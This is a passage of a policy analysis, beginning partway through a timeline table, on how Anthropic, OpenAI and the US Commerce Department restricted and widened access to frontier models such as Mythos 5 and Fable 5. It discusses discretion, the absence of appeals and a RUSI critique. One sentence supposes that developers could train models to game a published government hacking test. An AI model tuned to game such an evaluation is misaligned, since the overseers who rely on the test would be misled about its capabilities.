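| Before June | Opposition to 70 more users | White House | Kept the group small for a time | None |
| 2 June | Glasswing expansion | Anthropic, after talks with the government | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | General description |
| 12 June | Licence requirement | Commerce Department | Everyone lost Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | None |
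| 26 June | Exemption for trusted partners | Commerce Department | Over 100 American organisations got Mythos 5 | None |
| 26 June | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | A small group got it before the public | None reported |
| 30 June | Withdrawal of the requirement | Commerce Department | Fable 5 returned to the public | Conditions for Anthropic only |
| By November | Verification programmes | Anthropic | More organisations could get Mythos | Applicants can apply, but Anthropic decides |

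The first Glasswing release gave less access than a general release would have, but more than no release. The June expansion and the verification programmes widened access, and the licence requirement narrowed it. The exemption restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first, although Anthropic had just expanded Glasswing to more than 15 countries.

These measures were meant to prevent misuse or protect national security, and none capped how much one buyer could take, so they reveal little about whether limits on large buyers would work. They do show how much discretion officials can gain when they approve buyers one at a time.

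Anthropic published more about its criteria than the government did, but outsiders could not check whether it applied them evenly. Neither its Glasswing announcements nor the June order provides an appeal for organisations that do not get access. The order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court. Because the licence requirement relied on a statute, Legion LegalTech could argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers. An organisation that failed to become a trusted partner would have much weaker grounds for a legal challenge.

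RUSI accepts that developers may have good reasons to give different users different access. It objects that nobody has settled who sets the levels, by what published criteria, and what recourse an excluded organisation has. It contrasts the June order with the EU's AI Act, which gives officials published powers to demand information from developers and test their models. However, the EU's powers concern testing and do not determine which customers a developer serves.

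Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking test, developers could train their models to get the result they wanted, and attackers might learn something from it. The rules for choosing early users are less sensitive. A regulator could require these users to maintain software that many people depend on, store the model's findings securely and share their repairs. Anthropic published its estimate that an attack on most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people, a figure of little use to hackers.
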